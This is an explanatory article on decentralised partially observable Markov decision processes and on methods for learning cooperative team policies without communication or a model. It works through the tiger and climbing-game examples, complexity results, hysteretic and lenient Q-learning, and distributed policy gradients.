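# Learning decentralised policies for cooperative teams under partial observability, without communication or a known model

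## Teams with partial views: the Dec-POMDP model and why it is hard

A decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP) is a mathematical model of a team whose members share one reward but each see only part of the world. At every step, each member, or agent, chooses an action using only what it has seen and done so far. The agents' combined actions change the state of the world and determine the team's reward, and each agent then receives a new observation that its teammates do not see. *A Concise Introduction to Decentralized POMDPs* (Oliehoek and Amato, 2016) illustrates the model with robots that empty bins in an office. One robot can carry a small bin, but a large bin takes two, and no robot knows another's battery level or sensor readings. The model also fits two transmitters that share a channel and lose both messages if they send at the same time, and a network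 of battery-powered sensors that each decide when to switch on.

The economists Jacob Marschak (1955) and Roy Radner (1962) founded team decision theory, the study of people who share a goal but hold different information and each make a single decision. Later work let such teams act over many steps. Bernstein and colleagues, in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2000, online since 2013), gave this multi-step problem its present form by modelling it as a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and actions.

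### The formal model

In the notation of Seuken and Zilberstein (2005), in *Formal Models and Algorithms for Decentralized Control of Multiple Agents*, lightly adapted, a Dec-POMDP is a tuple $\langle I, S, \{A_i\}, P, \{\Omega_i\}, O, R, T\rangle$:

- $I$ is a finite set of $n$ agents.
- $S$ is a finite set of states, with a probability distribution $b_0$ over the starting state.
- $A_i$ is the set of actions open to agent $i$. One action from each agent makes a joint action $\mathbf{a} = \langle a_1, \dots, a_n\rangle$.
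- $P(s' \mid s, \mathbf{a})$ is the probability that the state changes from $s$ to $s'$ when the team takes $\mathbf{a}$.
- $\Omega_i$ is the set of observations that agent $i$ can receive. One for each agent makes a joint observation $\mathbf{o}$.
- $O(\mathbf{o} \mid \mathbf{a}, s')$ is the probability of joint observation $\mathbf{o}$ after action $\mathbf{a}$ has led to state $s'$.
- $R(s, \mathbf{a})$ is the reward, a single number for the whole team.
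- $T$ is the horizon, the number of steps in an episode.

An agent's local history at step $t$ is the sequence of its own actions and observations so far, $h_i = (a_i^0, o_i^1, \dots, a_i^{t-1}, o_i^t)$. A local policy $\pi_i$ maps each local history to an action, or to a probability for each action. A joint policy $\pi$ consists of one local policy per agent, and solving the Dec-POMDP means finding the joint policy with the highest expected total reward:

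$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} R(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t) \,\middle|\, b_0, \pi\right].$$

When an episode has no end, a discount factor $\gamma < 1$ multiplies the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$ so the sum stays finite.

Decentralisation restricts the form of the joint policy. A central controller could use any rule that maps all the agents' histories to a joint action, but a team must use a product of separate rules, $\pi(\mathbf{a} \mid \mathbf{h}) = \prod_i \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$, where $\mathbf{h}$ is the collection of all local histories. Agent 1 must therefore behave identically in two situations that differ only in what agent 2 has seen. *A First Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) notes that some deterministic joint policy is always optimal, so randomness does not help the team get round this restriction. Agents do benefit from memory,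 since a policy that reacts only to the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse than one that uses the whole history.

The Dec-POMDP model allows agents to signal to each other. If one robot can chalk a mark on a blackboard and another can see it, the mark is a message. The model treats it as an ordinary action followed by an ordinary observation, and the joint policy determines its meaning.

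### Two agents and a tiger

The standard small example comes from *Taming Decentralized POMDPs* (Nair, Tambe and colleagues, 2003), which adapted a well-known single-agent puzzle for a team. Two agents stand in a corridor with two doors. A tiger is behind one door and treasure is behind the other, with both arrangements equally likely. At every step, each agent listens, opens the left door or opens the right door. If both listen, the tiger stays where it is, and each agent independently hears it on the correct side with probability 0.85. If either opens a door, the tiger moves to a random side and both agents hear a meaningless sound, left or right with equal probability. A listening agent therefore cannot tell that its partner has just opened a door.

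| Joint action | Tiger on the left | Tiger on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Both listen | −2 | −2 |
| Both open left | −50 | +20 |
| Both open right | +20 | −50 |
| They open different doors | −100 | −100 |
| One listens, one opens left | −101 | +9 |
| One listens, one opens right | +9 | −101 |

Each agent loses 1 point for listening. The rewards favour acting together, because the reward for opening the treasure door is larger, and the penalty for opening the tiger's door is smaller, when both agents open it together than when one opens it alone.

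With three steps, the best joint policy is for each agent to listen twice, then open the opposite door if both its sounds came from the same side and listen again if they did not. The first two rounds of listening always subtract 4 points from the team's reward. The reward from the last step depends on how many of the four sounds, two per agent, were correct. The table below compares the agents acting separately with a team that pools its four sounds, opens the door opposite the majority and listens again on a tie.

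| Correct sounds | Probability | Acting apart | Reward | Pooled reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 0.5220 | Both open the treasure door | +20 | +20 |
| Three | 0.3685 | One opens it, one listens | +9 | +20 |
| Two, one for each agent | 0.0650 | Both listen | −2 | −2 |
| Two, both heard by one agent | 0.0325 | They open different doors | −100 | −2 |
| One | 0.0115 | One opens the tiger's door, one listens | −101 | −50 |
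| None | 0.0005 | Both open the tiger's door | −50 | −50 |

The probabilities are binomial. Four correct sounds, for instance, have probability $0.85^4 = 0.5220$, and three have $4 \times 0.85^3 \times 0.15 = 0.3685$. Weighting the rewards gives the value of acting apart:

$$-4 + 0.5220(20) + 0.3685(9) - 0.0650(2) - 0.0325(100) - 0.0115(101) - 0.0005(50) = 5.19.$$

For the pooled team the rows merge into a correct majority, a tie and a wrong majority:

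$$-4 + 0.8905(20) - 0.0975(2) - 0.0120(50) = 13.02.$$

The two teams hear the same sounds with the same accuracy, so the 7.8-point gap between them comes from not sharing. The team that doesn't share loses about 4.1 of those points when three sounds are correct, because the agent with mixed evidence waits and the team collects 9 instead of 20. It loses another 3.2 when both agents are confident and one is wrong. This happens only once in about thirty episodes, but the team loses 100 points each time, whereas a pooled team would have seen a tie and waited.

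The value of partial sharing lies between the values of no sharing and full sharing. Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis (2008) proved in *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* that a shorter communication delay can never lower the optimal value. In the tiger problem, if each agent learns its partner's sound one step late, the pair can compare first sounds before the last step. Their best choice is then to open a door together if those sounds agree and listen otherwise, which is worth 8.82 by the same arithmetic. No team can do better without pooling its observations than with pooling, so researchers use the pooled problem, which is easier to solve, as an upper bound.

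Adding a fourth step lowers the optimal value slightly, from 5.19 to 4.80 (*An Investigation into Mathematical Programming for Finite Horizon Decentralized POMDPs*, 2014). The agents cannot leave the corridor, so they must act in the extra step, and even the action with the smallest penalty reduces their total by 2 points unless the extra information makes up for it.

### The terms that learning methods use

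Methods that learn a joint policy from experience mostly use components from single-agent reinforcement learning. The value function $V^\pi(\mathbf{h})$ is the team's expected reward from joint history $\mathbf{h}$ onwards if every agent follows $\pi$. The Q function $Q^\pi(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a})$ is the expected reward if the team takes joint action $\mathbf{a}$ at $\mathbf{h}$ and follows $\pi$ afterwards. An agent can also keep a Q function over its own histories and actions, $Q_i(h_i, a_i)$, and choose the action with the highest value.

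A rollout is one simulated run of a policy, and its total reward is a sample of the policy's value, which can be very noisy. The listen-twice policy returns +16 in about half of runs and −104 or −105 in 4.4% of them. The mean is 5.19 and the standard deviation is 24, so estimating the mean to within half a point takes roughly 10,000 rollouts. Guarantees that hold for all policies at once need sample bounds, which are a separate theory.

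Policy gradient methods write the policy as a function with adjustable parameters $\psi$, such as the weights of a neural network, and move the parameters in the direction that raises expected reward. The simplest of them, REINFORCE, runs the policy and applies

$$\psi \leftarrow \psi + \alpha\, G\, \nabla \log \pi_\psi(a \mid h)$$

at each step, where $G$ is the reward from that step to the end of the run and $\alpha$ is a small step size. Actions that preceded high rewards become more likely. Because $G$ is as noisy as the rollouts it comes from, actor-critic methods replace it with a learned estimate. The actor is the policy being adjusted. The critic is a value estimate $\hat V$, and the update uses $r + \gamma\hat V(h') - \hat V(h)$ in place of $G$: the reward just received plus the estimated value of the new history, less the estimated value of the old one. The actor then learns from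 whether a step turned out better or worse than the critic predicted, and need not wait for the end of the run.

A best response is the policy that earns the team most while the other agents' policies stay fixed. Nair and colleagues' planning method starts from a random joint policy and replaces each agent's policy in turn with a best response to the others, stopping when no replacement helps. The team's value never falls along the way. The method ends at a Nash equilibrium, a joint policy that no single agent can improve by changing its own policy, but that equilibrium can be a bad one. Suppose both agents in the tiger problem open the left door at every step, which earns −15 per step on average. If one agent switched to listening, the average would fall to −46, and if it switched to the right door, the average would fall to −100. The pair is therefore in equilibrium at −45 over three steps,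 although the optimum is +5.19 and listening at every step earns −6. Nair and colleagues suggest random restarts as one way to escape poor equilibria.

Over a short horizon, a policy can be represented as a tree with an action at each node and a branch for each observation, but the number of nodes grows exponentially with the horizon. A finite-state controller instead has a fixed number of memory nodes. It selects an action based on its current node, then moves to the next node based on the observation. It can therefore run indefinitely, but it loses any information about the past that its nodes cannot store.

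### Counting the policies

Since some deterministic policy is optimal, one could in principle list them all, evaluate each and keep the best. An agent that follows a deterministic policy can work out its past actions from its observations, so its policy needs one action for every observation history. With $|\Omega_i|$ observations there are $1 + |\Omega_i| + \dots + |\Omega_i|^{T-1}$ such histories, and the number of deterministic joint policies is

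$$\prod_{i=1}^{n} |A_i|^{\frac{|\Omega_i|^T - 1}{|\Omega_i| - 1}}.$$

The horizon sits in an exponent of an exponent. For the tiger problem, with two agents, three actions and two observations:

| Horizon | Histories per agent | Policies per agent | Joint policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 27 | 729 |
| 3 | 7 | 2,187 | 4,782,969 |
| 4 | 15 | 14,348,907 | about 2 × 10¹⁴ |
| 6 | 63 | about 10³⁰ | about 1.3 × 10⁶⁰ |

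A computer that evaluated a million joint policies a second would take five seconds to evaluate them all at horizon 3 and six and a half years at horizon 4. The number of joint policies grows even faster with the horizon when each agent has more possible observations. Oliehoek and Amato list a benchmark in which two robots, each with four actions and five observations, push boxes around a grid. At horizon 4, it has about 7 × 10¹⁸⁷ joint policies.

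The number of policies alone does not explain the difficulty, however. In the tiger problem, a central controller that hears all the sounds chooses among nine joint actions based on four possible joint observations. By the same formula, it has $9^{21}$, or about $10^{20}$, policies at horizon 3, far more than the separated team has. Its problem is still easier, because it never has to search through all those policies.

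### Why a belief about the world is not enough

The controller can replace the history with a belief state, a probability for each state of the world that it updates by Bayes' rule after every action and observation. It can do this because two histories that lead to the same belief call for the same action. After two rounds of listening there are sixteen possible joint histories of sounds but only five beliefs, since the belief depends only on how many of the four sounds came from the left. The controller works backwards from the last step, finding the best action for each belief once.

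An agent in a Dec-POMDP cannot do the same, because Bayes' rule requires the joint action and the joint observation, and the agent has only its own share of each. Even a correct belief about the state would not be enough to choose an action, because the agent's reward also depends on what its partner is about to do. An agent that has heard the tiger on the left twice, with its partner listening both times, can put the probability that the tiger is on the left at $0.7225/0.745$, or 97%. If its partner follows the listen-twice policy, opening the right door is the best move and is worth 11.1 points on average. If the partner's policy is instead to listen twice and then open the left door whatever it heard, opening the right door guarantees −100, listening averages about −98, and joining the partner at the left door, where the tiger almost certainly is, averages −48. The best action changes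 from opening the right door to opening the left, although the agent's evidence and its belief about the tiger are the same.

Nair and colleagues explain that once the other agents' policies are fixed, the remaining agent faces an ordinary single-agent problem whose hidden state consists of the true state and everything the others have observed. A belief over those pairs is enough to act on, but the number of pairs grows exponentially with time, and the belief is valid only for the partner policies used to compute it. A central planner can assume those policies and work out the consequences, but an agent whose partners are still learning has no stable policies to assume. Oliehoek and Amato write that, in general, there is no known way to compress an agent's own history without risking a worse policy, although events that the whole team sees can supply common information to plan on.

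### What NEXP-completeness settles

Bernstein and colleagues showed that finding an optimal policy for a finite-horizon Dec-POMDP is NEXP-complete, even with only two agents. NEXP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time, where the solution itself may be exponentially long. The yes-or-no problem here is whether any joint policy reaches a given value within a horizon shorter than the number of states. It is in NEXP because a computer can check a joint policy, written out as a table of histories and actions, by computing its value in exponential time. They proved that it is as hard as any problem in NEXP by encoding a tiling puzzle in which each agent has to place a tile in a grid using only local information, and the tiles have to be consistent with one another.

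No algorithm solves every Dec-POMDP in polynomial time, because NEXP provably contains problems that cannot be solved in polynomial time. The corresponding statement about NP-complete problems is still a conjecture. Accepting a slightly worse joint policy does not help in the worst case, since Rabinovich and colleagues proved in 2003 that finding one within a fixed margin of the best is also NEXP-complete. If NEXP is larger than the class of problems solvable in exponential time, as most theorists expect, exact solution takes more than exponential time in the worst case. The known exact methods take doubly exponential time. With an unlimited horizon the problem is undecidable, as it already is for a single agent with partial observations.

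*Decentralized Control of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, by Amato, Chowdhary and colleagues, compares the general problem with easier related problems, and the comparison shows what makes it hard.

| What the agents can rely on | Worst-case complexity, finite horizon |
|---|---|
| Every agent sees the full state | P-complete |
| All observations reach everyone at once, free of charge | PSPACE-complete |
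| Independent transitions, observations and rewards | P-complete |
| Independent transitions and observations, joint reward | NP-complete |
| Pooled observations would reveal the state, but agents cannot pool them | NEXP-complete |
| No special structure | NEXP-complete |

Transition independence means that each agent has its own part of the state, which only its own actions change: $P(s' \mid s, \mathbf{a}) = \prod_i P_i(s_i' \mid s_i, a_i)$. The two rows on independence also assume that the agents' combined observations determine the state. Each agent then sees its own part exactly and learns nothing more about its teammates from its history, so a policy can map the current local state and time step to an action. Transition independence without independent observations leaves the problem NEXP-complete. Assuming only that the combined observations determine the state also leaves it NEXP-complete.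 The difficulty therefore comes more from the agents' separate views than from noise in their sensors.

The theorem concerns the worst case over all Dec-POMDPs, and particular problems can be much easier. In a master's thesis, Koops (2025) extended the horizon that exact methods can reach on all the hard standard benchmarks. For longer horizons, one of his algorithms found better policies than earlier methods on several benchmarks, and another showed that these policies were near-optimal by computing upper bounds for a team that periodically learns the true state. The theorem also has no bearing on whether a team can find a policy good enough to use, which is what most practical methods aim for.

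The theorem is about the computation required of a planner that is given the complete tables $P$, $O$ and $R$, not about how much experience a learner needs. But learning from samples does not avoid that computation. Anyone who has the tables can write a program that draws samples from them, so a fast learner that always found the optimum would also be a fast randomised planner for every Dec-POMDP.

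### What "no model" and "no communication" can mean

Learning methods described as needing no model of the world may work in two quite different situations. In one, the learner has a simulator, a program that returns sampled states, observations and rewards without giving their probabilities. The user can restart it, compare two joint policies from the same starting point, and fail a thousand encounters with the tiger while using up only computing time. Some simulators also let the user read or set the hidden state. In the other situation, the learner has only live experience, so mistakes lose real reward and nobody can reset the world to repeat a run. *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty in Multi-Agent and Multi-Robot Systems*, a 2018 overview by Amato, counts methods that rely on a simulator as planning methods. It adds that deep reinforcement learning, which trains large neural networks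 by trial and error, needs so much data that it usually depends on a simulator too. A learner may instead have recorded runs, which it can study as often as it likes but cannot use to try anything new.

"No communication" is ambiguous in the same way. Agents in a Dec-POMDP never exchange messages while acting, beyond what they can signal through the environment, but the phrase leaves open what they may exchange while learning. Under centralised training with decentralised execution, the learning algorithm may use any available information, including all the agents' observations, their policies and the true state, as long as the finished policies use only local histories. Under decentralised training, the algorithm that updates agent $i$ has access only to that agent's history, action and new observation, and the shared reward.

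An agent can use that shared reward to infer the hidden state and its partner's action. A tiger agent that opens the right door and receives +9 can deduce that the tiger was on the left and that its partner was listening, whereas +20 would mean that the partner had opened the same door. For this reason, agents in planning models normally do not see rewards while they act, and the designer should include anything they need to know in their observations. A learner may therefore use a signal in training that its finished policy will not have.

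The two distinctions are not fully independent. A simulator allows centralised or decentralised training, since whoever runs it can log everything or hide it. Amato concludes that agents must learn in a decentralised way if they learn while deployed and cannot communicate. Each agent then learns alongside others whose behaviour is also changing, so what it has learned can stop being true. In the tiger problem, an agent whose partner opens a door at every step hears only uninformative sounds, and it correctly learns that listening is worthless. If the partner later begins to listen, listening becomes useful and the agent's earlier data are misleading.

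## Independent Q-learning: each member treats the others as environment

Independent Q-learning gives each agent its own copy of a standard single-agent algorithm and treats the teammates as part of the environment. Ming Tan tested it in 1993, and many later methods modify it. Agent $i$ usually takes the action with the highest estimated value $Q_i(h_i, a_i)$, but with a small probability $\epsilon$ it explores by picking one at random. When an action brings reward $r$ and a new observation, the agent extends its history from $h_i$ to $h_i'$ and updates

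$$Q_i(h_i,a_i) \leftarrow Q_i(h_i,a_i) + \alpha\,\delta, \qquad \delta = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_i(h_i', a') - Q_i(h_i,a_i).$$

The error $\delta$ measures how much better the step turned out than the agent had estimated, and the step size $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves. The agent needs no model, no messages and no knowledge that it has teammates, although its rewards and observations depend on their actions.

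### Why the convergence proof fails

For a single agent, Q-learning converges to the correct values if the agent keeps trying every action in every situation and its step size shrinks at a suitable rate. The proof assumes that the same action after the same history always has the same probability of leading to each reward and observation. Teammates who are still learning break that condition, as in the tiger problem. For agents that can see the state, *On the Fundamental Limitations of Decentralized Learnable Reward Shaping* (2025) expresses the problem as

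$$P_i(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} P(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i}) \prod_{j \neq i} \pi_j(a_j \mid s),$$

where $a_{-i}$ stands for the teammates' actions. The true transition probabilities $P$ never change, but $P_i$, the probabilities that agent $i$ experiences, change whenever a teammate's policy does. Under partial observability, what the agent's own history implies about its teammates' histories changes too. The agent's estimates therefore mix data from several different versions of the team.

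Learning in turns would keep the other policies fixed, but the team would have to coordinate the turns. Independent learners may still converge even though the proof no longer applies. Amato describes it as an open question which assumptions make independent Q-learning converge, and to what. Independent policy gradient methods, by contrast, converge to a local optimum under mild assumptions.

### The climbing game

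*The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) removes states and observations to study coordination in isolation. Two agents each pick an action, receive the same reward and play again, so the update reduces to $Q_i(a_i) \leftarrow Q_i(a_i) + \alpha(r - Q_i(a_i))$. In the simplest game, each agent has two actions, and both receive a reward of 10 if their actions match and 0 otherwise. Independent learners quickly learned to match, settling on each of the two matches in about half the trials.

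Their climbing game is harder. With the actions relabelled $a$, $b$ and $c$, the rewards are:

| | Agent 2 plays $a$ | Agent 2 plays $b$ | Agent 2 plays $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays $a$ | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Agent 1 plays $b$ | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Agent 1 plays $c$ | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best outcome is $(a,a)$. But early in learning, agent 2 acts roughly at random, so agent 1's average rewards are $(11-30+0)/3 = -6.33$ for $a$, $(-30+7+6)/3 = -5.67$ for $b$ and $(0+0+5)/3 = 1.67$ for $c$. Agent 2's averages also favour $c$. If agent 2 splits its other choices equally between $b$ and $c$, agent 1 does best with $a$ only when agent 2 plays $a$ more than 61% of the time.

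Both agents therefore first settle on $c$, which earns 5. Agent 1 then learns that $b$ earns 6 against a partner playing $c$. Once agent 1 has switched, agent 2 learns that playing $b$ too raises the reward to 7. They stay at $(b,b)$ because an agent that tries $a$ alone loses the team 30 points.

Claus and Boutilier argue informally for a theorem that such learners almost surely end at an equilibrium if their step sizes shrink suitably, they keep sampling every action and their exploration fades. The pair $(b,b)$ is an equilibrium, so the theorem does not rule out this outcome. Claus and Boutilier also tested joint-action learners, which see the partner's actions and estimate a value for every pair of actions. These learners still choose by averaging those values, weighted by how often the partner has played each action, and they performed much like the independent ones.

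### Four different errors

Wei and Luke (2016), in *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games*, call the attraction to $c$ relative overgeneralisation, meaning that an agent prefers an action that does tolerably well with many partner actions to one that does best with the right partner action. This can happen even if the partner is not learning. If the partner always played at random, $c$ would be the best response, and more data would only make the agent more certain of that.

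Non-stationarity makes an agent's estimates outdated. While agent 1 plays at random, agent 2's average reward for $b$ is −7.67, but once agent 1 settles on $b$, the true value is 7. With $\alpha = 0.1$, agent 2 must try $b$ about 26 times before its estimate exceeds 6, the reward for playing $c$. If it explores in 10% of rounds and divides those rounds equally among three actions, this takes roughly 780 rounds. A larger step size would speed up the correction, but it would not raise the average reward for $a$ against a random partner.

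Teammates' exploration adds noise even when their policies have stopped changing. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, point out that if each of $n$ agents explores with probability $\epsilon$, at least one explores with probability $1-(1-\epsilon)^n$. At $\epsilon = 0.1$ that is 19% for two agents and 65% for ten. Suppose the pair has reached $(a,a)$ and agent 1 correctly values $a$ at 11. If agent 2 explores $b$ once, agent 1's estimate drops to 6.9, and three such rounds in a row take it just below zero. Reducing exploration over time limits the damage, but how much depends on the rate of decline. In a related game with a −100 penalty for some mismatches, Matignon and colleagues varied only this rate, and the share of runs that reached an optimal pair ranged from 0% to 97%.

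Credit is unclear because all agents receive the same reward, regardless of which ones earned it. In one simulation, 270 small actuators push an object across a surface, but only the 16 under or beside it affect its movement at any step. The other 254 receive the same reward whatever they do. If teammates' policies were fixed, these irrelevant rewards would average out, so their main effect is to slow learning. Plain Q-learning still made progress on this task. After 300 trials, the agents needed about 20 steps to deliver the object; the minimum is about three.

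### Hysteretic learning: smaller steps after bad surprises

In 2000, Martin Lauer and Martin Riedmiller proposed to remedy overgeneralisation by never lowering an estimate. In the climbing game, agent 1's estimates then rise to the best reward each action has earned, 11 for $a$, 7 for $b$ and 5 for $c$, so the agent chooses $a$. They proved that their method, distributed Q-learning, finds an optimal joint policy if the agents see the full state and the environment is deterministic. To avoid mismatches between equally good joint actions, each agent keeps its current choice until another action has a higher estimate.

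Hysteretic Q-learning, which Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat introduced in *Hysteretic Q-Learning* in 2007, is less extreme. It uses step size $\alpha$ when $\delta \geq 0$ and a smaller one, $\beta$, when $\delta < 0$. Their experiments on the climbing game used $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.01$. Suppose agent 1's estimate for $a$ starts at zero and its partner plays $a$, $b$ and $c$ in turn:

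- The reward of 11 gives $0 + 0.1(11) = 1.10$ under either rule.
- The reward of −30 gives $1.10 - 0.1(31.10) = -2.01$ under the plain rule, but $1.10 - 0.01(31.10) = 0.79$ under the hysteretic rule.
- The reward of 0 brings the plain estimate up to −1.81 and the hysteretic one down to 0.78.

The same sequence of partner actions gives the following estimates for agent 1's three actions. The long-run values are the levels the estimates settle around if the partner keeps playing at random.

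| Agent 1's action | Plain, three updates | Hysteretic, three updates | Plain, long run | Hysteretic, long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | −1.81 | 0.78 | −6.33 | 6.67 |
| $b$ | −1.20 | 0.99 | −5.67 | 4.76 |
| $c$ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.67 | 4.17 |

After three updates the hysteretic learner still ranks $b$ first, but in the long run it ranks $a$ first. The long-run value of $a$ is where upward and downward steps balance, $0.1(11-Q) = 0.01(30+Q) + 0.01Q$, which gives $Q = 6.67$. By the same calculation, $\beta$ must be less than a seventh of $\alpha$ for both agents to rank $a$ first against a random partner.

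Across 3,000 trials of 7,500 rounds each, plain learners ended at the optimal pair 12.1% of the time and hysteretic learners 99.5%. Results under partial observability were mixed. In one test, four predators with coarse vision had to surround a moving prey on a small grid. In the 2007 experiments, plain learners found no workable strategy after ten million steps, while hysteretic learners reached about 115 captures per 1,000 steps. The experiments in the 2012 survey used team rewards instead of individual ones, and less exploration. In those experiments, plain learners began to capture the prey and then improved faster than hysteretic learners.

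Optimism misleads an agent when rewards are random, because the agent cannot tell a lucky draw from a partner's good choice. Suppose $(b,b)$ pays 14 or 0 with equal probability, so that its average is still 7. An agent that never lowers its estimates will value $b$ at 14 and prefer it to $a$. A hysteretic agent with $\beta = 0.1\alpha$, whose partner always plays $b$, will value it at about 12.7, still above 11. No fixed ratio of $\beta$ to $\alpha$ solves both problems, because the estimate falls below 11 only if $\beta > 0.27\alpha$, while ranking $a$ first against a random partner requires $\beta < \alpha/7$.

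In the survey, hysteretic learners found the best pair of actions in every run of the original climbing game, in 82% of runs when some rewards were random, and in no runs when all rewards were random. Distributed Q-learning's success rate fell from 100% to 7% when some rewards were random.

### Lenient learning: less optimism with experience

Wei and Luke's lenient algorithm makes each learner less optimistic over time. Early on, the learner ignores most low rewards because they mostly reflect its partners' poor choices. Later, when the partners have improved, it counts nearly all rewards, so its estimates approach the true averages, which corrects overestimates caused by lucky rewards.

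In a one-step game, each action $a$ has a temperature $T(a)$ that starts at 50 and falls by 0.5% each time the agent chooses it. The agent always learns from a reward at least as high as its estimate for that action. It learns from a lower reward only with probability $1 - e^{-1/(\theta T(a))}$, where the designer sets $\theta$. With $\theta = 1$, this probability is 2% at first, 22% after the agent has chosen the action 500 times and 95% after 1,000 times. The average temperature also controls exploration, with choices nearly random at high temperatures and fully greedy once the average falls below 2.

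The right amount of leniency depends heavily on the game. Wei and Luke tuned $\theta$ to $10^7$ for the original climbing game, $10^3$ when some rewards were random and 10 when all were. With these values, an agent must choose an action about 3,900, 2,100 or 1,200 times, respectively, before it counts more than half of the low rewards. Across twelve games, the lenient algorithm was in the top-performing group more often than any of its six rivals. But Wei and Luke noted that no existing algorithm completely solved the fully random climbing game. Their agents also knew the current state. Amato notes that under partial observability, an agent needs a temperature for every pair of local history and action, and the number of pairs grows exponentially with the horizon.

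### A recurrent network with synchronised replay

A table of Q values has the same growth problem. *Deep Decentralized Multi-task Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Omidshafiei, Pazis and colleagues, 2017) replaced each agent's table with a recurrent neural network, which compresses the local history into an internal memory that it updates after every observation. The networks were trained with the hysteretic rule.

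Deep Q-learning normally relies on experience replay, in which the agent stores past experience and repeatedly trains on random samples of it. Replay can break coordination when agents sample separately. If two agents earn the same reward when both play $a$ as when both play $b$, one may happen to train mostly on episodes where $a$ succeeded and the other on episodes where $b$ did. Each then learns an action that is sensible on its own but doesn't match the other's.

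In the method of Omidshafiei and colleagues, each agent stores its own observations, actions and rewards by episode and time step. The agents agree on a random seed before training, so they draw the same episodes and starting steps without exchanging messages, and each trains on its own record of them. Amato places this kind of prior agreement in a grey area between decentralised and centralised training.

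In the test tasks, two or three agents chased moving targets on a grid whose edges wrapped around. The team earned 1 point only if it captured all the targets simultaneously. In the harder version, each agent had its own target but did not know which target was its own, and the targets sometimes disappeared from view. Movement was also noisy.

On an 8 × 8 grid with two agents and one always visible target, the hysteretic network earned 0.76 on average and the same network without hysteresis earned 0.05. With two targets, each hidden 30% of the time, the non-hysteretic version became unstable on a 5 × 5 grid and failed to learn on larger ones, while the hysteretic version performed well up to 7 × 7. The hysteretic version also coordinated three agents on a 4 × 4 grid where only 0.02% of joint states gave a reward. The experiments did not vary the synchronisation, so they do not show how much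 the shared seed contributed.

The best results came from making downward steps 40–50% as large as upward ones, which is much less optimistic than in the climbing game. The networks still predicted higher returns than the team earned, so their Q values were more useful for choosing actions than for predicting performance.

### Independent learners in 2025 and 2026

Independent Q-learning is still used, largely as a baseline. *Coordination Matters* (2026) compares it, as a fully decentralised method, with centralised methods and methods that pool information only during training. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends independent learners for their simplicity and scalability, but warns that they ignore non-stationarity and the need to coordinate. It discusses independent PPO, an actor-critic method, alongside independent Q-learning.

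The textbook also lists methods that can stabilise such learners. One is recurrent memory, as in Omidshafiei and colleagues' networks. Another is to attach a "fingerprint" to stored experience, indicating how far training had progressed, so the network can distinguish old teammate behaviour from new. A third is parameter sharing, in which all agents train one network. This works well for interchangeable agents but can fail when agents need different roles, and it requires pooling their data during training.

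*Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses experiments across a wide range of conditions to examine when coordination emerges among fully independent learners. The learners' behaviour fell into distinct regimes, which the paper attributes to non-stationarity.

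## Policy search by gradient: two learners on a small soccer field

Policy search adjusts a policy directly instead of deriving it from Q values. In *Learning to Cooperate via Policy Search*, Peshkin, Kim and colleagues (2000) applied it to teams with partial views, a setting in which they considered value-based methods generally inappropriate. In their method, distributed gradient descent, each agent runs REINFORCE on its own policy, using its own history and the shared reward. Despite its name, the method performs gradient ascent on value. Each agent's policy either reacts to the latest observation alone or uses a finite-state controller.

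### The sampled gradient

Let $z$ be one complete run and $G(z)$ its total discounted reward. The value of a policy with parameters $\psi$ is $V(\psi) = \sum_z \Pr(z \mid \psi)\, G(z)$. The probability of a run is the product of the environment's probabilities for the starting state, transitions and observations, which the learner is not given, and the policy's probability $\pi_\psi(a_t \mid h_t)$ for the action at each step.

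It does not need them, because $\nabla \Pr(z \mid \psi) = \Pr(z \mid \psi)\, \nabla \log \Pr(z \mid \psi)$. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the environment's terms disappear on differentiation because they do not contain $\psi$:

$$\nabla V(\psi) = \mathbb{E}\left[G(z) \sum_t \nabla \log \pi_\psi(a_t \mid h_t)\right].$$

An action cannot affect rewards that came before it, so those pairs of actions and rewards average to zero and can be dropped. What remains is

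$$\nabla V(\psi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t \sum_{\tau \le t} \nabla \log \pi_\psi(a_\tau \mid h_\tau)\right].$$

The learner runs the policy, computes the quantity in brackets and takes a small step in that direction. This estimate is noisy but correct on average. One version of the paper ended the inner sum at $t-1$, which omits the action that produced the reward, so a one-step game would have no gradient. Peshkin and colleagues include it in a corrected version.

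### Why separate updates equal one joint update

Now suppose the policy belongs to a team. Each agent $i$ has its own parameters $\psi_i$, and the joint policy is the product $\prod_i \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$. The logarithm splits again:

$$\nabla_{\psi_j} \log \prod_i \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i) = \sum_i \nabla_{\psi_j} \log \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i) = \nabla_{\psi_j} \log \pi_j(a_j \mid h_j).$$

Only agent $j$'s term survives, because no other agent's action probabilities depend on $\psi_j$. Its update is therefore

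$$\psi_j \leftarrow \psi_j + \alpha \sum_t \gamma^t r_t \sum_{\tau \le t} \nabla_{\psi_j} \log \pi_j(a_j^\tau \mid h_j^\tau),$$

and agent $j$ has everything on the right-hand side in its own record. A central learner that adjusted all the parameters at once would make exactly the same changes after the same run. This is the equivalence theorem of Peshkin and colleagues.

The agents do not need to communicate or have a model of the environment, but they must receive the same reward signal and update their policies at the same times with the same step size. They also cannot share parameters, because a shared parameter would appear in several agents' gradient terms.

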